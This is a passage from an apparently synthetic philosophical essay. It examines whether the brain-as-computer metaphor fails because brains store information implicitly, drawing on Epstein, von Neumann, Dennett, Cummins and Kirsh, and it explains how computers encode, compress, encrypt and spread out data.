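# Explicit and Implicit Information in Brains and Computers, and the Limits of the Computer Metaphor

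## The computer metaphor and the argument against it

The computer metaphor describes the brain as a computer and thoughts as its data or software. It took hold in psychology and neuroscience after the first electronic computers appeared in the 1940s, and most people who study cognition still work with some version of it. One popular objection is that a computer stores each item of information as a symbol at a known place, while a brain spreads what it has learned across the connections among its cells, so that no item has a place of its own. Some critics conclude from this only that the brain is not a computer. Others also conclude that nobody could read a memory out of a brain, copy a brain into a machine, or expect such a copy to have a mind. *The empty brain* (2016), by the psychologist Robert Epstein, is the best-known popular argument of this kind.

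### Neurons, synapses and representations

These cells are neurons, and a human brain has about 86 billion of them. A neuron has a cell body, short branches (dendrites) that receive signals, and usually one long branch (the axon) that sends them. The signal is an electrical pulse. In *The Computer and the Brain*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1958) put it at about 50 millivolts, lasting about a millisecond. A pulse either dies out at the start or travels down the axon in a nearly standard form. The axon meets another cell at a synapse, where the arriving pulse makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire its own pulse.

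Synapses differ in strength, meaning how far one arriving pulse pushes the receiving cell towards firing. In the simplest model, a neuron adds up the strengths of the synapses active at a given moment and fires if the total reaches a threshold. Suppose two axons reach a neuron whose threshold is 2, and each synapse has strength 1. The neuron fires only when both pulses arrive together, so it performs the logical operation "and". If each strength increases to 2 and the wiring stays the same, the neuron fires when either pulse arrives, so it performs "or".

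Real neurons are more complicated, as von Neumann stressed. One cell may have hundreds of synapses, and their positions may matter as well as their number. But the toy case shows why anyone would look for memory in the connections, since experience could lastingly change what a network does without adding a part to it. Von Neumann listed changes in the connections among several guesses about where memory might lie, but admitted that he knew as little about its location as the Greeks who put the mind in the diaphragm.

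A representation is a state of a system that stands for something and guides what the system does. The philosopher Frances Egan notes in *How to think about mental content* that most theorists of cognition think human cognitive abilities depend on representations. She separates the vehicle, which is the physical state that does the representing, from the content, which is what it represents. For example, a pattern of eight bits in a computer's memory can stand for the letter d. The vehicle is a row of electrical charges and the content is the letter, which looks nothing like the charges. Epstein opens his essay by saying that scientists will never find a copy of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony in a brain. An engineer who took apart a laptop with a recording of the Fifth on it would also find no music, only charges that stand for it under a certain scheme.

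### From hydraulics to computers

People compared nerves with machines long before computers existed. In the 1630s Descartes proposed that the brain moved the body hydraulically, much as water moved the statues he had seen in Parisian parks. Cobb (2021) recounts in *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain* that anatomists later cut nerves open and found no such fluid.

The next comparison was with the telegraph. In an 1851 lecture, the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond said that the telegraph and the nervous system were related in their effects and perhaps also in their causes. Otis (2002), in *The Metaphoric Circuit*, contrasts this with the doubts of du Bois-Reymond's contemporary Claude Bernard, who suspected that such comparisons expressed a way of seeing and added little knowledge. The comparison was still useful to Hermann von Helmholtz, who pointed out in 1863 that a telegraph wire can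 ring a bell or explode a mine, depending on the apparatus at its end. He argued that nerves, too, all carry one kind of signal, which the brain interprets in different ways. The anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal used the telegraph to explain the single neuron but in 1894 rejected it as a model of the whole brain, because a fixed grid of wires cannot improve with exercise.

People at first used the brain to describe computers. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described neurons as simple logical elements. Von Neumann (1945) used their work in *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* to describe a computer that did not yet exist. He called its parts "organs". He wrote that its arithmetic, control and memory units corresponded to the associative neurons of the human nervous system, and its input and output to the sensory and motor neurons. *The brain is a computer is a brain* (Baria and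 Cross, 2021) traces how people have compared computers to brains and brains to computers. The word "computer" first meant a person who did calculations, and a popular book of 1949 was called *Giant Brains or Machines That Think*. People now say that they lack the bandwidth for a task and that their laptop is sleeping.

Von Neumann reversed the comparison in the lectures that became *The Computer & the Brain*. Epstein writes that he "stated flatly" there that the nervous system is "prima facie digital". Von Neumann did use that phrase, but a few pages later he explains that he meant "prima facie" as a qualification, and by the end of the book he has moved well away from the claim. Nerves signal the intensity of a stimulus by the frequency of their pulses, usually between 50 and 200 a second. This allows a precision of two or three decimal places, where a computer doing work of similar complexity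 would need ten or twelve. In exchange, the nervous system gains reliability, because losing a pulse hardly changes a frequency, while losing a digit can make a number meaningless. Von Neumann concluded that the brain uses a statistical notation unlike that of any known computer, but he still called it a computing machine. He thus accepted, in one of the metaphor's founding texts, that brains and computers encode things differently, but he did not think this refuted the metaphor.

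In *The cognitive revolution*, George Miller (2003) dates the conception of cognitive science, the study of the mind as a processor of information, to 11 September 1956, the second day of a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Epstein traces the field to Miller's 1951 book *Language and Communication*, but Miller recalls that the book's preface professed a bias towards behaviourism, the doctrine that psychology should study only observable behaviour. The first two talks on that morning in 1956 show that cognitive science involved both symbols and neural networks from the start. The first was on Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's "logic machine", a program that worked with symbols. In the second, a group from IBM described using the largest computer then available to test Donald Hebb's theory of cell assemblies, groups of neurons that learning binds together.

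### "The empty brain"

Epstein's essay appeared in the online magazine Aeon on 18 May 2016. The education writer Stephen Downes (2016), in a post also headed *The empty brain*, begged learning theorists to read it. Epstein accepts that computers store, retrieve and process symbols, and that algorithms guide everything they do. He says organisms do none of this. In his view, a baby is born with senses, reflexes and ways of learning, but it has no data, rules or representations and never develops any.

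Epstein's main example is a classroom exercise. He asks a student to draw a dollar bill on the board in as much detail as possible, covers the drawing, tapes up a real bill and asks for a second drawing. An intern, Jinny Hyun, made both drawings for his essay. The one from memory was far worse, though she had seen dollar bills thousands of times. Epstein argues that if her brain had stored a representation of the bill, she could have retrieved it and used it. He concludes that there is none, and that a thousand years of neuroscience will not find one. In his view, seeing dollar bills had changed her brain so that she could, up to a point, re-experience seeing one. Memorising the bill would only have prepared her better to draw it, just as a pianist gets better at playing a concerto without storing a copy of the sheet music in the brain.

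This is a weak test, because a different kind of stored representation predicts the same result. An artificial neural network is a program made of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. A network trained on a large set of images need not keep any of them. Training adjusts the weights until they capture what the images have in common, and networks of the time tended to generate fuzzy images. A compressed, learned representation would also produce a poor copy. Somebody who looks at banknotes mainly to see what they are worth might well remember the numbers in the corners and forget the scrollwork.

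Epstein says that a person who learns a song has "changed in an orderly way", which is compatible with storage, since a neural network stores information through orderly changes to its weights. Epstein himself mentions Eric Kandel, who won a Nobel Prize for identifying chemical changes at the synapses of a sea snail after it learns something. He also allows that if Jinny had never seen a dollar bill, her first drawing would probably not have resembled one at all. So the bills she had seen left something behind that guided her hand, and that is much of what a representation requires. A critic can reply that guiding a hand is not yet the same as standing for a dollar bill. Philosophers disagree about that, and comparing two drawings cannot settle it. The exercise is evidence against an exact picture in the head that its owner can consult at will, but hardly anyone in neuroscience believes in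 such a picture.

Epstein's other example is a baseball player catching a fly ball. In 1995, Michael McBeath and colleagues proposed that the player runs so as to keep the ball in a constant visual relationship to home plate and the surroundings. This is simpler than estimating the force and angle of the hit, computing the ball's path and running to where it ends. Epstein calls the simpler method "completely free of computations, representations and algorithms". It doesn't require an internal model of the ball's flight, but the player's brain must still register how the ball is drifting across the view and use that to guide the running. A programmer could give a robot the same rule in a few lines of code.

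Nautilus' *Yes, Your Brain Does Process Information* (2016) reports another objection, from David Krakauer, a complex-systems theorist at the Santa Fe Institute. He thinks Epstein confuses the technical and everyday senses of "information" and "computation". In the technical sense, information is a reduction of uncertainty, which engineers can measure, and Krakauer credits this way of treating the brain with cochlear implants. That seems a fair answer to the claim that brains do not process information, but a weaker one to the claim that they do not store representations, because something can reduce uncertainty without representing anything. The length of a shadow on the pavement, for example, reduces uncertainty about the time of day, but the pavement would not normally be said to represent the time.

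Epstein also argues from history. Following the writer George Zarkadakis, he counts six metaphors for human intelligence, from clay to the computer, and expects the computer metaphor to be abandoned like the others. A year earlier, Gary Marcus's *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer* (2015) had reviewed much the same poor record, including Descartes's pump and Freud's steam engine, but reached the opposite conclusion. The record is a reason for caution, but the earlier metaphors were not all equally wrong. Nerves do carry electrical signals, although they contain no hydraulic fluid.

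Epstein argues that uploading a person's mind into a computer will never happen, partly because the brain has no software to move. He also describes what he calls the uniqueness problem, which is that two people who hear the same concert will change in different ways because a lifetime of other experiences has already shaped each brain. Even if someone could take a snapshot of all 86 billion neurons and simulate their state, he writes, the pattern "would mean nothing outside the body of the brain that produced it". He thinks that understanding even the basics might require knowing the strengths of 100 trillion connections, the states of more than 1,000 proteins at each connection, and the brain's activity from moment to moment. Citing the neurobiologist Steven Rose, he suggests that one might also need to know the owner's life story.

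Some of these points matter more for interpreting a brain than for copying it. The uniqueness of each brain is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn the code of one brain and use it to read another. It is less obviously a problem for copying a single brain whole, since that doesn't require knowing what the connections mean. Similarly, a person's life story might help a great deal in interpreting their brain, but the brain itself has to run on whatever traces that life has left in it. The proteins and the moment-to-moment activity are a more serious problem for copying, because they affect how much there is to copy.

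### The argument in steps

Epstein's essay runs several claims together, and so do many people who argue as he does. Pulled apart, they make an argument with two premises and four conclusions:

- P1: Computers hold information explicitly.
- P2: Brains hold information implicitly, spread over many connections.
- C1: So the brain is not a computer.
- C2: So nobody can read the brain's contents out of its structure.
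- C3: So nobody can simulate the brain.
- C4: So a simulation of a brain would not have a mind.

This argument is a reconstruction, and few authors hold every step. Epstein does not quite hold P2, since he denies that brains store information at all; "implicitly" is a milder description of what he calls orderly change. In the passage on uploading, he supposes for the sake of argument that someone has simulated the neurons, so his position there is closer to C4 than to C3. The philosopher John Searle and the neuroscientist Romain Brette reject the computer metaphor for other reasons, which concern the nature of computation and programs.

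C1 follows from the premises if P1 covers every computer and P2 means that brains hold nothing explicitly. Those are strong readings, and a single computer that works with spread-out information would make P1 false.

The other three conclusions need additional premises. C2 needs the premise that nobody can recover information from the connections that carry it, which is far from obvious. In a 1958 passage that Cobb quotes, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the contrary possibility that anyone who understood the brain's "wiring diagram" should in principle be able to discover exactly what an organism remembers.

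C3 needs something like the premise that one must decode a system before simulating it, or that computers can simulate only other computers. The second premise is false, since computers simulate storms. A remark by the psychologist Stuart Sutherland, which Cobb also quotes, counts against the first. In 1974, Sutherland imagined that scientists had a complete wiring diagram of one human brain, with the exact transmission probabilities at every synapse and everything else needed for an exact simulation. He said they would then have simulated the brain's workings without having understood them. If he was right, C2 could be true and C3 false.

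C4 needs the premise that having a mind depends on how a system holds its information, or on something else that a simulation leaves out, such as living tissue. Whether a simulated brain would have a mind matters little unless somebody could build one, so C4 matters most to people who suspect that C3 is false.

The word "implicit" is also ambiguous. People apply it to a memory spread over thousands of synapses, to a fact that a person has never considered but could work out at once, such as that no elephant has ever been prime minister, and to a skill like riding a bicycle, which most riders cannot put into words. A computer might have some of these and lack others, so P2 may well be true in one sense of the word and false in another. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives the word a more exact sense by dividing representation into explicit, implicit and tacit. "Explicitly" in P1 also needs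 to be clarified, starting with what a computer does when it stores a number.

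## How a computer stores and finds information

A computer usually stores the number 65 as a row of electrical states, each either high or low. An engineer could instead use a single voltage, such as 0.65 volts, much as early televisions used a voltage to represent the brightness of each point in a picture. But electrical noise can alter that voltage and so change the number it represents.

### From voltages to bits

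MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017), a lecture for engineering students, describes a chain of simple circuits that process a picture encoded as voltages. Some circuits copy the voltage they receive, and others swap black and white. The picture should come out unchanged after an even number of swaps, but it comes out blurred. Each circuit adds a small error, which the next circuit cannot distinguish from a slightly different shade of grey. The errors accumulate, so the picture gets worse as the chain gets longer.

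Digital circuits avoid this by using only two ranges of voltage. A low voltage counts as 0, a high one counts as 1, and designers don't guarantee how a circuit will treat voltages in between. Designers also require every circuit to send cleaner signals than it has to accept. In one of the lecture's examples, a circuit accepts anything up to 1 volt as a 0 and anything from 3 volts up as a 1, but it must send 0s at 0.5 volts or less and 1s at 3.5 volts or more. Suppose a 0 leaves one circuit at 0.5 volts and interference on the wire raises it to 0.9. The next circuit, an inverter that turns 0s into 1s, still accepts it as a 0 and sends out a 1 at 3.5 volts or more, so the interference isn't passed on.

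Each of these two-way states is a bit. Because every step restores the bits, the thousandth copy of a file is normally identical to the first. An unusually large burst of noise can still flip a bit, but engineers can add spare bits that reveal the error. In the main memory of most computers, each bit is a tiny electric charge that leaks away in a fraction of a second, so the memory chip must also keep restoring every bit by reading it and writing it back at full strength.

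Eight bits make a byte, which can take 256 different patterns. When a byte represents a number, its positions from right to left have the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 128, and the number is the sum of the values wherever there is a 1. The byte 01000001 has a 1 in the positions for 64 and 1, so it represents the number 65.

### Addresses and stored programs

*Lecture 1* of Brown University's course on computer systems compares memory to a vast set of post-office boxes. Each box holds one byte and has a number, called its address. A laptop with 8 gibibytes of memory has 8,589,934,592 boxes. To read a byte, the processor sends an address to the memory, which returns the contents of that box. To write a byte, it sends an address and a new byte, which replaces the old one. Both operations work the same way regardless of what the byte stands for.

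A program can treat neighbouring boxes as one larger number. Two bytes can hold numbers up to 65,535, and four can hold numbers up to about 4 billion. Brown University's *Lecture 2* explains that boxes can also hold the address of another box, called a pointer. Pointers let a program follow a list whose items are scattered around memory, since each item can include the address of the next.

According to Priestley and Haigh, engineers developed the idea of numbered storage locations gradually during the 1940s, and von Neumann did not fully state it in his 1945 draft on the EDVAC. The idea was in place a year later, when Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann wrote *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument*. They planned a memory that would hold about 4,000 numbers, each 40 binary digits long, in positions with serial numbers.

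They also proposed writing the program's instructions as numbers and keeping them in the same memory as the data. A part of the machine called the control would fetch the instruction at location n, carry it out and go on to location n + 1, unless an instruction sent it elsewhere. Since instructions were numbers, a program could change them. Suppose one instruction adds the number at location 100 to a running total. By changing the 100 in that instruction to 101, then 102, and so on, the program can add up a long table with only a few instructions.

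Burks and colleagues added the condition that the machine must be able to tell a number from an instruction in some way. A modern processor generally carries out a byte as an instruction if it fetches it as the next step of a program, and uses it as data if it fetches it for a calculation. In one demonstration, a Brown University lecturer replaces the adding function in a small program with the numbers 141, 4, 55 and 195. The program declares them as a plain list of data, but they are also the four bytes that make an Intel processor add two numbers. When the program sends the processor to that list, the processor adds correctly.

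### One byte, several meanings

A program that does arithmetic treats the byte 01000001 as the number 65, while a text editor treats it as the letter A. In a simple greyscale image, where 0 is black and 255 is white, it is a dark grey pixel. In 32-bit code for x86 processors, the family found in most PCs, it is an instruction to add one to a register, a small store inside the processor. In 64-bit mode on the same processor, it modifies the instruction that follows it.

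The byte itself doesn't determine which of these it is. Reading it as the letter A follows ASCII, a convention that gives each character a pattern of seven bits. *ASCII format for Network Interchange* (Cerf, 1969) recommended ASCII for the network that later grew into the internet, with a 0 in front to fill the byte. The standard that Cerf reproduced prescribes no meaning for its printed characters beyond what their users understand by them. A later edition, *7-Bit American National Standard Code for Information Interchange* (ANSI, 1986), adds that people may also read the same patterns as the numbers from 0 to 127.

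Even computers that shared the code sometimes used it differently. Cerf mentions that a full stop marked the end of a line on the machine at SRI, a research institute in California, while the machine at the University of California, Los Angeles, used a different character. ASCII also has a Shift Out character, which tells the receiving machine to interpret later bytes by another table until a Shift In arrives, so whether 01000001 is an A can depend on a byte that came long before it.

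Stored bits are therefore explicit only relative to a reader that follows a convention, whether that reader is a person, a program or a circuit. A text editor can immediately use a byte in a file as the letter A, but a processor that reached the same byte, in the same physical state, while running 32-bit code would treat it as an instruction to add one. The philosopher Hugh Clapin reached a similar conclusion about neural networks in *What, exactly, is explicitness?* (1999), which criticises a theory of consciousness that depends on a contrast between explicit patterns of activity and inexplicit weights. He argued that nobody can decide which states are explicit without considering the processes that use them.

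Once engineers have built a convention into a machine, it is a fact about how that machine behaves, so the byte's content does not depend on personal preference. A processor that reaches the byte in 32-bit mode will add one to the register even if a person chooses to regard the byte as a letter.

### Compressed, encrypted and spread-out files

P1, the premise that computers hold information explicitly, fits a plain text file well. Each letter has its own byte at its own address, and almost any program can display the text. But many ordinary files are not stored this way.

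Most digital photographs are in a compressed format called JPEG. To make a JPEG, a program divides the picture into blocks of 64 pixels and records each block as a mixture of up to 64 standard patterns of light and shade. The amount of each pattern affects every pixel in the block. The program records a block's average brightness only as a difference from the previous block's, so a viewer has to decode the earlier blocks to find it. No byte in the file is the brightness of any one pixel. The lecturer at Brown University hid the four adding bytes in the JPEG of the course logo. An image viewer turns them into slightly discoloured pixels, while a processor directed to their position in the file runs them as an instruction and adds two numbers.

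A defender of P1 could reply that the computer unpacks the photograph before showing it, and that each pixel then has its own bytes. This is true, and it distinguishes the computer from a system that can never unpack what it has stored. But the reply changes the premise from how computers store information to what they can produce from it when needed. If we judge computers by what they can produce, we should judge brains the same way, and spread-out storage is not enough to show what a brain can or can't produce.

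Encryption makes information unreadable without a key. One simple method uses a secret key as long as the message and flips each bit of the message where the key has a 1. With the key 00110110, the letter A, 01000001, becomes 01110111, which a text editor would display as "w". Anyone with the key can flip the same bits back. Someone without it can't learn anything about the original letter from the "w", because each of the 256 possible bytes would become "w" under exactly one key. If the key is random and the sender never uses it again, no amount of computing will recover the message without it.

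Everyday encryption uses much shorter keys, often of 256 bits. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, so trying them all is possible in principle but not in practice. Every bit of an encrypted file is stored at a known address, but someone without the key still can't read its contents.

A computer does not always need to unpack data to use it, either. *Compiled Obfuscation for Data Structures in Encrypted Computing* (Breuer, 2019) describes processors that take encrypted inputs, produce encrypted outputs, and keep the data encrypted throughout. The aim is to protect users from the people who run the machine, who do not have the key and so could not read the data.

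Computers can also spread information out. The memory that Burks and colleagues planned in 1946 had 40 storage tubes, each holding one digit of every number in a definite place. They chose this arrangement partly because the machine could fetch all 40 digits at once, 40 times faster than taking them one by one from a single tube.

Error-correcting codes can remove even that. Suppose a file consists of the word "At", which in ASCII is the numbers 65 and 116. Call them a and b, and store a different mixture of the two on each of three disks:

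- Disk 1 holds a + b, which is 181.
- Disk 2 holds a + 2b, which is 297.
- Disk 3 holds a + 3b, which is 413.

No disk holds either letter, but any two disks are enough to recover both. If disk 3 fails, subtracting 181 from 297 gives b = 116, and subtracting 116 from 181 gives a = 65. Real systems use arithmetic that keeps each result small enough to fit in a byte. The method does not require any disk to hold the original data, but many systems leave it intact on some disks and store mixtures only on the others, because this makes reading faster.

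Whether information is stored in one place does not determine whether it can be read. The encrypted file can be unreadable even when it is all on one disk. No single disk holds the word "At", but anyone who knows the mixing rule can read it, so spreading information over many parts does not by itself hide it. A better argument for C2, the conclusion that nobody can read a brain's contents out of its structure, would be that nobody has the brain's equivalent of the mixing rule and that it may be very hard to discover.

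P1 is true of bits. Each bit in memory has its own physical state, and the processor can fetch it by its address. But each synapse also has its own location and strength, so the contrast with brains is weak at this level. The popular argument is about larger items, such as songs and banknotes, and P1 is false if it means that a computer stores every such item in its own place. Artificial neural networks, which run on ordinary computers, spread what they have learned much more widely than a JPEG spreads the information in an image.

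### Levels that engineers keep apart

When a program uses an address, the processor usually looks it up in a table, kept by the operating system, to find the data's physical location. The University of Washington's *Memory & Data I* (2025) describes 64-bit addresses, which could in principle refer to any of about 18 billion billion bytes, far more than a laptop contains. The operating system can move a program's data to another part of the memory, or to a disk and back, and then update the table so that the program can keep using the same addresses.

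Engineers design computers in levels like this so that people who work on one level can ignore most of the details of the level below. MIT OpenCourseWare explains that a circuit designer can connect ready-made blocks without knowing how each one works, because each block is guaranteed to produce a proper output for every proper input. A programmer can tell a machine to multiply two numbers without knowing how it does so. Burks and colleagues pointed out that a machine could multiply with a dedicated circuit or by a series of additions. The choice affects speed and cost but not the answer. Similarly, ANSI left other standards to specify how to record ASCII characters on punched cards or magnetic tape.

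This is why the same program can run on different chips. A programmer writes an instruction to add two numbers in a language such as C, and a program called a compiler translates it into bytes. For an Intel processor, these may be the four bytes from the Brown demonstration. The processor in a phone usually needs different bytes, so the programmer runs a different compiler on the same text, and the phone produces the same sum. Chips with quite different circuits can also run identical bytes if their makers follow the same specification.

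The separation between levels is not perfect. O'Neill (2026), in *Introduction & Bits and Bytes*, warns computing students that these abstractions have limits, especially when there are bugs. On some memory chips, for example, rapidly and repeatedly reading one row of bits can flip bits in the next row, and researchers have used this to take control of a computer. This should be impossible by the rules of the level above. Engineers try to fix such faults, but nobody designed the brain to keep its levels separate, and it is an open question whether it has any levels that a copy could safely ignore.

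## Explicit, implicit and tacit representation

In *Styles of Mental Representation* (1982), Dennett argued that cognitive scientists had concentrated on explicit representations and neglected what he called tacit ones, such as a pocket calculator's know-how. The calculator can add two numbers that nobody has typed into it before, and it does so without searching a stored list of sums or following a written rule of arithmetic.

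### Dennett's three styles

*Mental Explicitness* (Steiner, 2005) quotes Dennett's definition of explicit representation. The system must contain a physical object, such as a string of symbols, in a place where it can affect what the system does. The object must belong to a scheme that gives it a meaning, and the system must be able to read it. A letter A in a text file on a laptop qualifies, because the file contains a byte for it, ASCII gives the byte its meaning and a text editor can read it. A printout of the file, placed inside the laptop's case, is not an explicit representation for the laptop, which cannot read it.

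Dennett uses "implicit" for whatever follows logically from what a system represents explicitly. In an example from Spitzer's *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a system explicitly represents that Eeyore is a donkey and that all donkeys have ears. It therefore implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if it has never drawn that conclusion. Because "implicit" has many other uses, "logically implicit" is a less ambiguous name for this. The definition is so broad that a program that stores the axioms of geometry also implicitly represents every theorem that follows from them, including theorems it could not derive in any practical amount of time.

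The calculator's ability to add fits neither description. Engineers could build a calculator that looked up its answers in a table, and each entry would be an explicit representation. But a table for adding any two eight-digit numbers would need about 10^16 entries, so they use a circuit instead. A simple adding circuit works on binary digits, one column at a time from the right. In each column, one part of the circuit outputs a 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, which gives that column's digit of the answer. Another part outputs a 1 if at least two inputs are 1, which is carried to the next column. To add 2 and 2, which are both 10 in binary, the circuit produces a 0, then another 0 with a 1 to carry, then the carried 1, giving 100, which is 4 in binary.

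No part of this circuit contains the statement that 2 + 2 = 4, or any statement about carrying. The numbers the user types, the intermediate results and the answer are all explicit. The know-how that connects them is built into the way the circuit works, and Dennett calls this tacit representation. The rules of arithmetic explain the circuit's design, because the engineers followed them, but the circuit does not look them up when it calculates.

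### The chess program and its queen

Dennett also tells of a chess programmer who said of a rival's program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent who knew this could expect to chase the queen around the board. But nothing in the program amounted to the sentence "I should get my queen out early". In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) asked how such information could be in the program. He called information inexplicit if a system has it without a symbol with that content. The term covers both logically implicit and tacit information.

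Cummins first sets aside the uninteresting possibility that the program might have a rule for bringing out its highest-rated piece in certain positions. If those positions tend to occur early, the running program will construct the goal "bring out the queen" explicitly in its memory, even though the programmer never wrote it down. Cummins is concerned with what the system constructs as it runs, so searching the program's text would not settle whether a goal is explicit.

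Even if the program never constructs that goal, the information could still lie in the order in which it does things. Cummins gives the example of a program for finding faults in electrical circuits, which checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. So if the program is checking the capacitors, the power supply must be all right, though the program may have no record of this in memory. Cummins calls such information control-implicit and says that it is present in almost every computer program.

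The chess program could come to bring its queen out early in the same way. It might consider its lowest-rated pieces first and turn to the queen only if it finds no acceptable move for the others, which ought to delay the queen's moves. But its programmers, thinking mainly of the middle and end of the game, might also have made it give high scores to aggressive moves. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the program would reject the weaker pieces' moves and get to the queen far too soon.

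Other information, which Cummins calls domain-implicit, lies partly in a system's surroundings. He imagines giving a friend directions to his house that mention only left and right turns and counts of junctions and houses. The directions can be wrong about where he lives, for example if they lead to the bus depot. But they do not contain his address, and nobody could work it out without following them through the streets or on a detailed map. If he also gave directions to Paul's house, the friend could not tell from the two sets alone whether Cummins and Paul lived in the same place. The chess program's habit might be domain-implicit if its poor tactics for controlling the centre led good opponents to reply in ways that left only the queen to protect its knights.

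Domain-implicit information makes it harder to read a brain's contents from its structure, which gives some support to C2. A researcher with a perfect map of the connections, but no knowledge of the body and surroundings in which they worked, might be like a reader who has the directions but no map of the town. This is less of a problem for copying, because a photocopy of the directions leads to the same house as the original, as long as its user starts from the same place.

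### Having a rule and following it

Cummins also distinguishes between representing a rule and executing it. His example is FIXIT, a program that finds faults in household appliances. When a toaster won't start, most people remember that appliances need to be plugged in and infer that they should check the plug, whereas an expert just checks it. A programmer could store the expert's rule, "if the appliance doesn't start, find out whether it is plugged in", in memory as an item that FIXIT reads and can reason about. The programmer could also make the rule one of FIXIT's own instructions. FIXIT would then do what the rule prescribes without representing it, just as a rubber band stretches when pulled without representing the rule "if pulled, stretch".

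A suitable program can use a rule stored in memory as a premise, compare it with experience and replace it if it turns out to be bad advice, but it cannot do this with a rule that is one of its own instructions. So Cummins would not say that a chess program with the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen" believes it should bring its queen out early. The program is only disposed to do what its programmer believed it should, though it does represent other things, such as where the pieces are.

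Cummins argues that a chess program's stored instructions are a representation for a different system, the interpreter, which is the program that reads the instructions and carries them out. The interpreter uses the file of instructions as data, while the chess program never reads it. This answers an apparent counterexample from the machines that Burks and colleagues planned in 1946, which kept instructions in the same memory as data. On such a machine, the instruction about the queen is a row of bits at a known address, so it would seem explicit. If engineers built the same chess player as a special-purpose circuit, there would be no file and the rule would be present only in the wiring, but the player would make the same moves.

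So it makes little sense to ask whether a computer holds a rule explicitly without saying which part or level of the computer one means. The same bits can be explicit for the interpreter and inexplicit for the chess program that runs on it.

### Explicitness as a matter of degree

In everyday speech, people call something explicit if somebody has put it into words. A person who asks "When did you stop being a bachelor?" explicitly asks for a date and only implies that the other person is now married. Kirsh (2003), in *Implicit and Explicit Representation*, uses the sentence "Police police police police police" to show a problem with this idea. The sentence is grammatical and has one meaning, which is that police officers whom other police officers monitor also monitor police officers. All the words are there, so the meaning should be explicit, but few readers can work it out easily.

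Kirsh proposes measuring explicitness by how much computation a system needs to extract the content. The numeral "5" and the expression "the fifth root of 3125" both stand for the number five. The numeral is more explicit because English speakers can read the number directly from it, whereas most would have to calculate the root. Neuroscientists similarly call information in the brain explicit if a very simple calculation can extract it from the activity of neurons.

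By this measure, explicitness also depends on who or what reads the representation. Somebody who has memorised the powers of 5 will see at once that the fifth root of 3125 is 5. The byte 01000001 is an explicit 65 for a processor, but most people would have to work it out. Practice can therefore make a representation more explicit for a person without changing the representation.

The ordinary files of the previous section fall at different points on Kirsh's scale. Plain text is very explicit for a text editor. The brightness of a pixel in a JPEG is less explicit, because a viewer has to calculate it. An encrypted file is fairly explicit for a machine with the key. For a machine without the key, recovering the content takes so much computation that Kirsh would not say the file represents it at all. He sets this limit because a representation is supposed to carry information reliably to something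 that can use it. His own example is a visual system that works out the shapes of objects by a method that succeeds only if surfaces are mostly smooth. A scientist can describe the method as assuming smoothness, but the visual system does not represent that assumption, even implicitly, if it cannot recover and use it.

In 1990 Kirsh had proposed a more exact test, under which information is explicit only if the system can read it in constant time. A process takes constant time if the number of steps does not grow with the size of what it works on. A processor that has an address can fetch the byte there in about the same number of steps whether the memory has a thousand bytes or a billion. Looking for a name in an unsorted list fails the test, because a list twice as long takes about twice as long to search.

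The cognitive scientist Robert Hadley objected that this test is far too strict, since it would rule out almost every sentence in any natural language. Longer sentences generally take longer to understand, yet a written sentence is most people's idea of an explicit representation. A defender of Kirsh could set a maximum length and allow as much time as the longest permitted sentence requires, but the choice of limit would be somewhat arbitrary. In his 2003 article, Kirsh still treated constant time as a mark of explicitness, but as one end of a continuum, so the exact limit matters less.

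Steiner objects that Kirsh, and even more so Clapin and the philosopher Andy Clark, describe how easily a system can get at information when they should describe how the information is physically present. Clark, for example, judges explicitness by how easily a system can use a piece of information and in how many ways. Steiner argues that this test excludes states in specialised parts of the brain that do one job and are closed off from everything else, even though these states have a distinct physical form and clearly affect behaviour. He also objects that it treats a memory somebody could easily recall like one they are recalling now, because he thinks only what is present at the time is explicit.

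By his own definition, a system explicitly represents something at a given moment if it then contains a distinct physical structure whose function is to carry that content. These structures can share parts, so one neuron can belong to the patterns for a face, a voice and a street, as long as each pattern as a whole differs from the others. His definition excludes complete overlap, where the same physical parts carry several contents at once and nothing distinguishes the vehicle of one from the vehicle of another. He says this often happens with what a neural network stores in its weights. Clark would call such knowledge explicit if the network could readily use it.

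Both sides have a point, and they agree about clear cases such as the letter in the text file. It seems reasonable to call content "explicit" only if it has its own token and the system can use it with little or no further processing, and to say which condition fails when only one does. However, content that is easy to use in one task may not be easy to use in others. For tsvibt (2023), explicitness depends on how readily a mind can combine something with everything else it contains. A student, for example, may be able to define every term in a theorem and still be unable to do anything with the theorem.

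### Knowledge that people cannot report

Psychologists usually use "implicit" differently, to describe knowledge that affects what people do but that they cannot put into words or become aware of. In a typical priming experiment, people sort a list of words into alphabetical order, with no hint that the experimenter is interested in their memory. Later the experimenter flashes real and invented words on a screen, each for about a twentieth of a second, and asks which are real. People recognise the words from the list more often than other real words, though they never tried to learn them.

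The psychologist Arthur Reber showed people strings of letters generated by an artificial grammar. They could then judge whether new strings obeyed the grammar with better than chance accuracy, but they could not state its rules. In blindsight, some patients with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet when pressed to guess whether there is a light in that area, they often guess correctly.

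Steiner argues that whether a person knows something implicitly is a separate question from whether their brain represents it implicitly. In priming, and more debatably in blindsight, he thinks the brain probably represents the content explicitly even though the person has no conscious access to it. If a patient with blindsight can guess where a light is, some brain state may well represent the light's position and guide the guess, even though the parts of the brain that produce speech and awareness do not use that state.

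Conversely, people can easily report some information that is only logically implicit in other things they know until someone asks, such as the fact that no elephant has ever been prime minister. Computers show both combinations. A navigation program stores in memory thousands of intermediate distances that it never displays to the driver, and it can display a total journey time that it computes only when the driver asks.

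A cyclist's inability to explain how to balance on a bicycle is weak evidence for P2, the premise that brains hold information implicitly. The cyclist could be unable to describe the skill whether the brain has a separate token for each part of it or spreads it over millions of connections.

### Dreyfus on common sense

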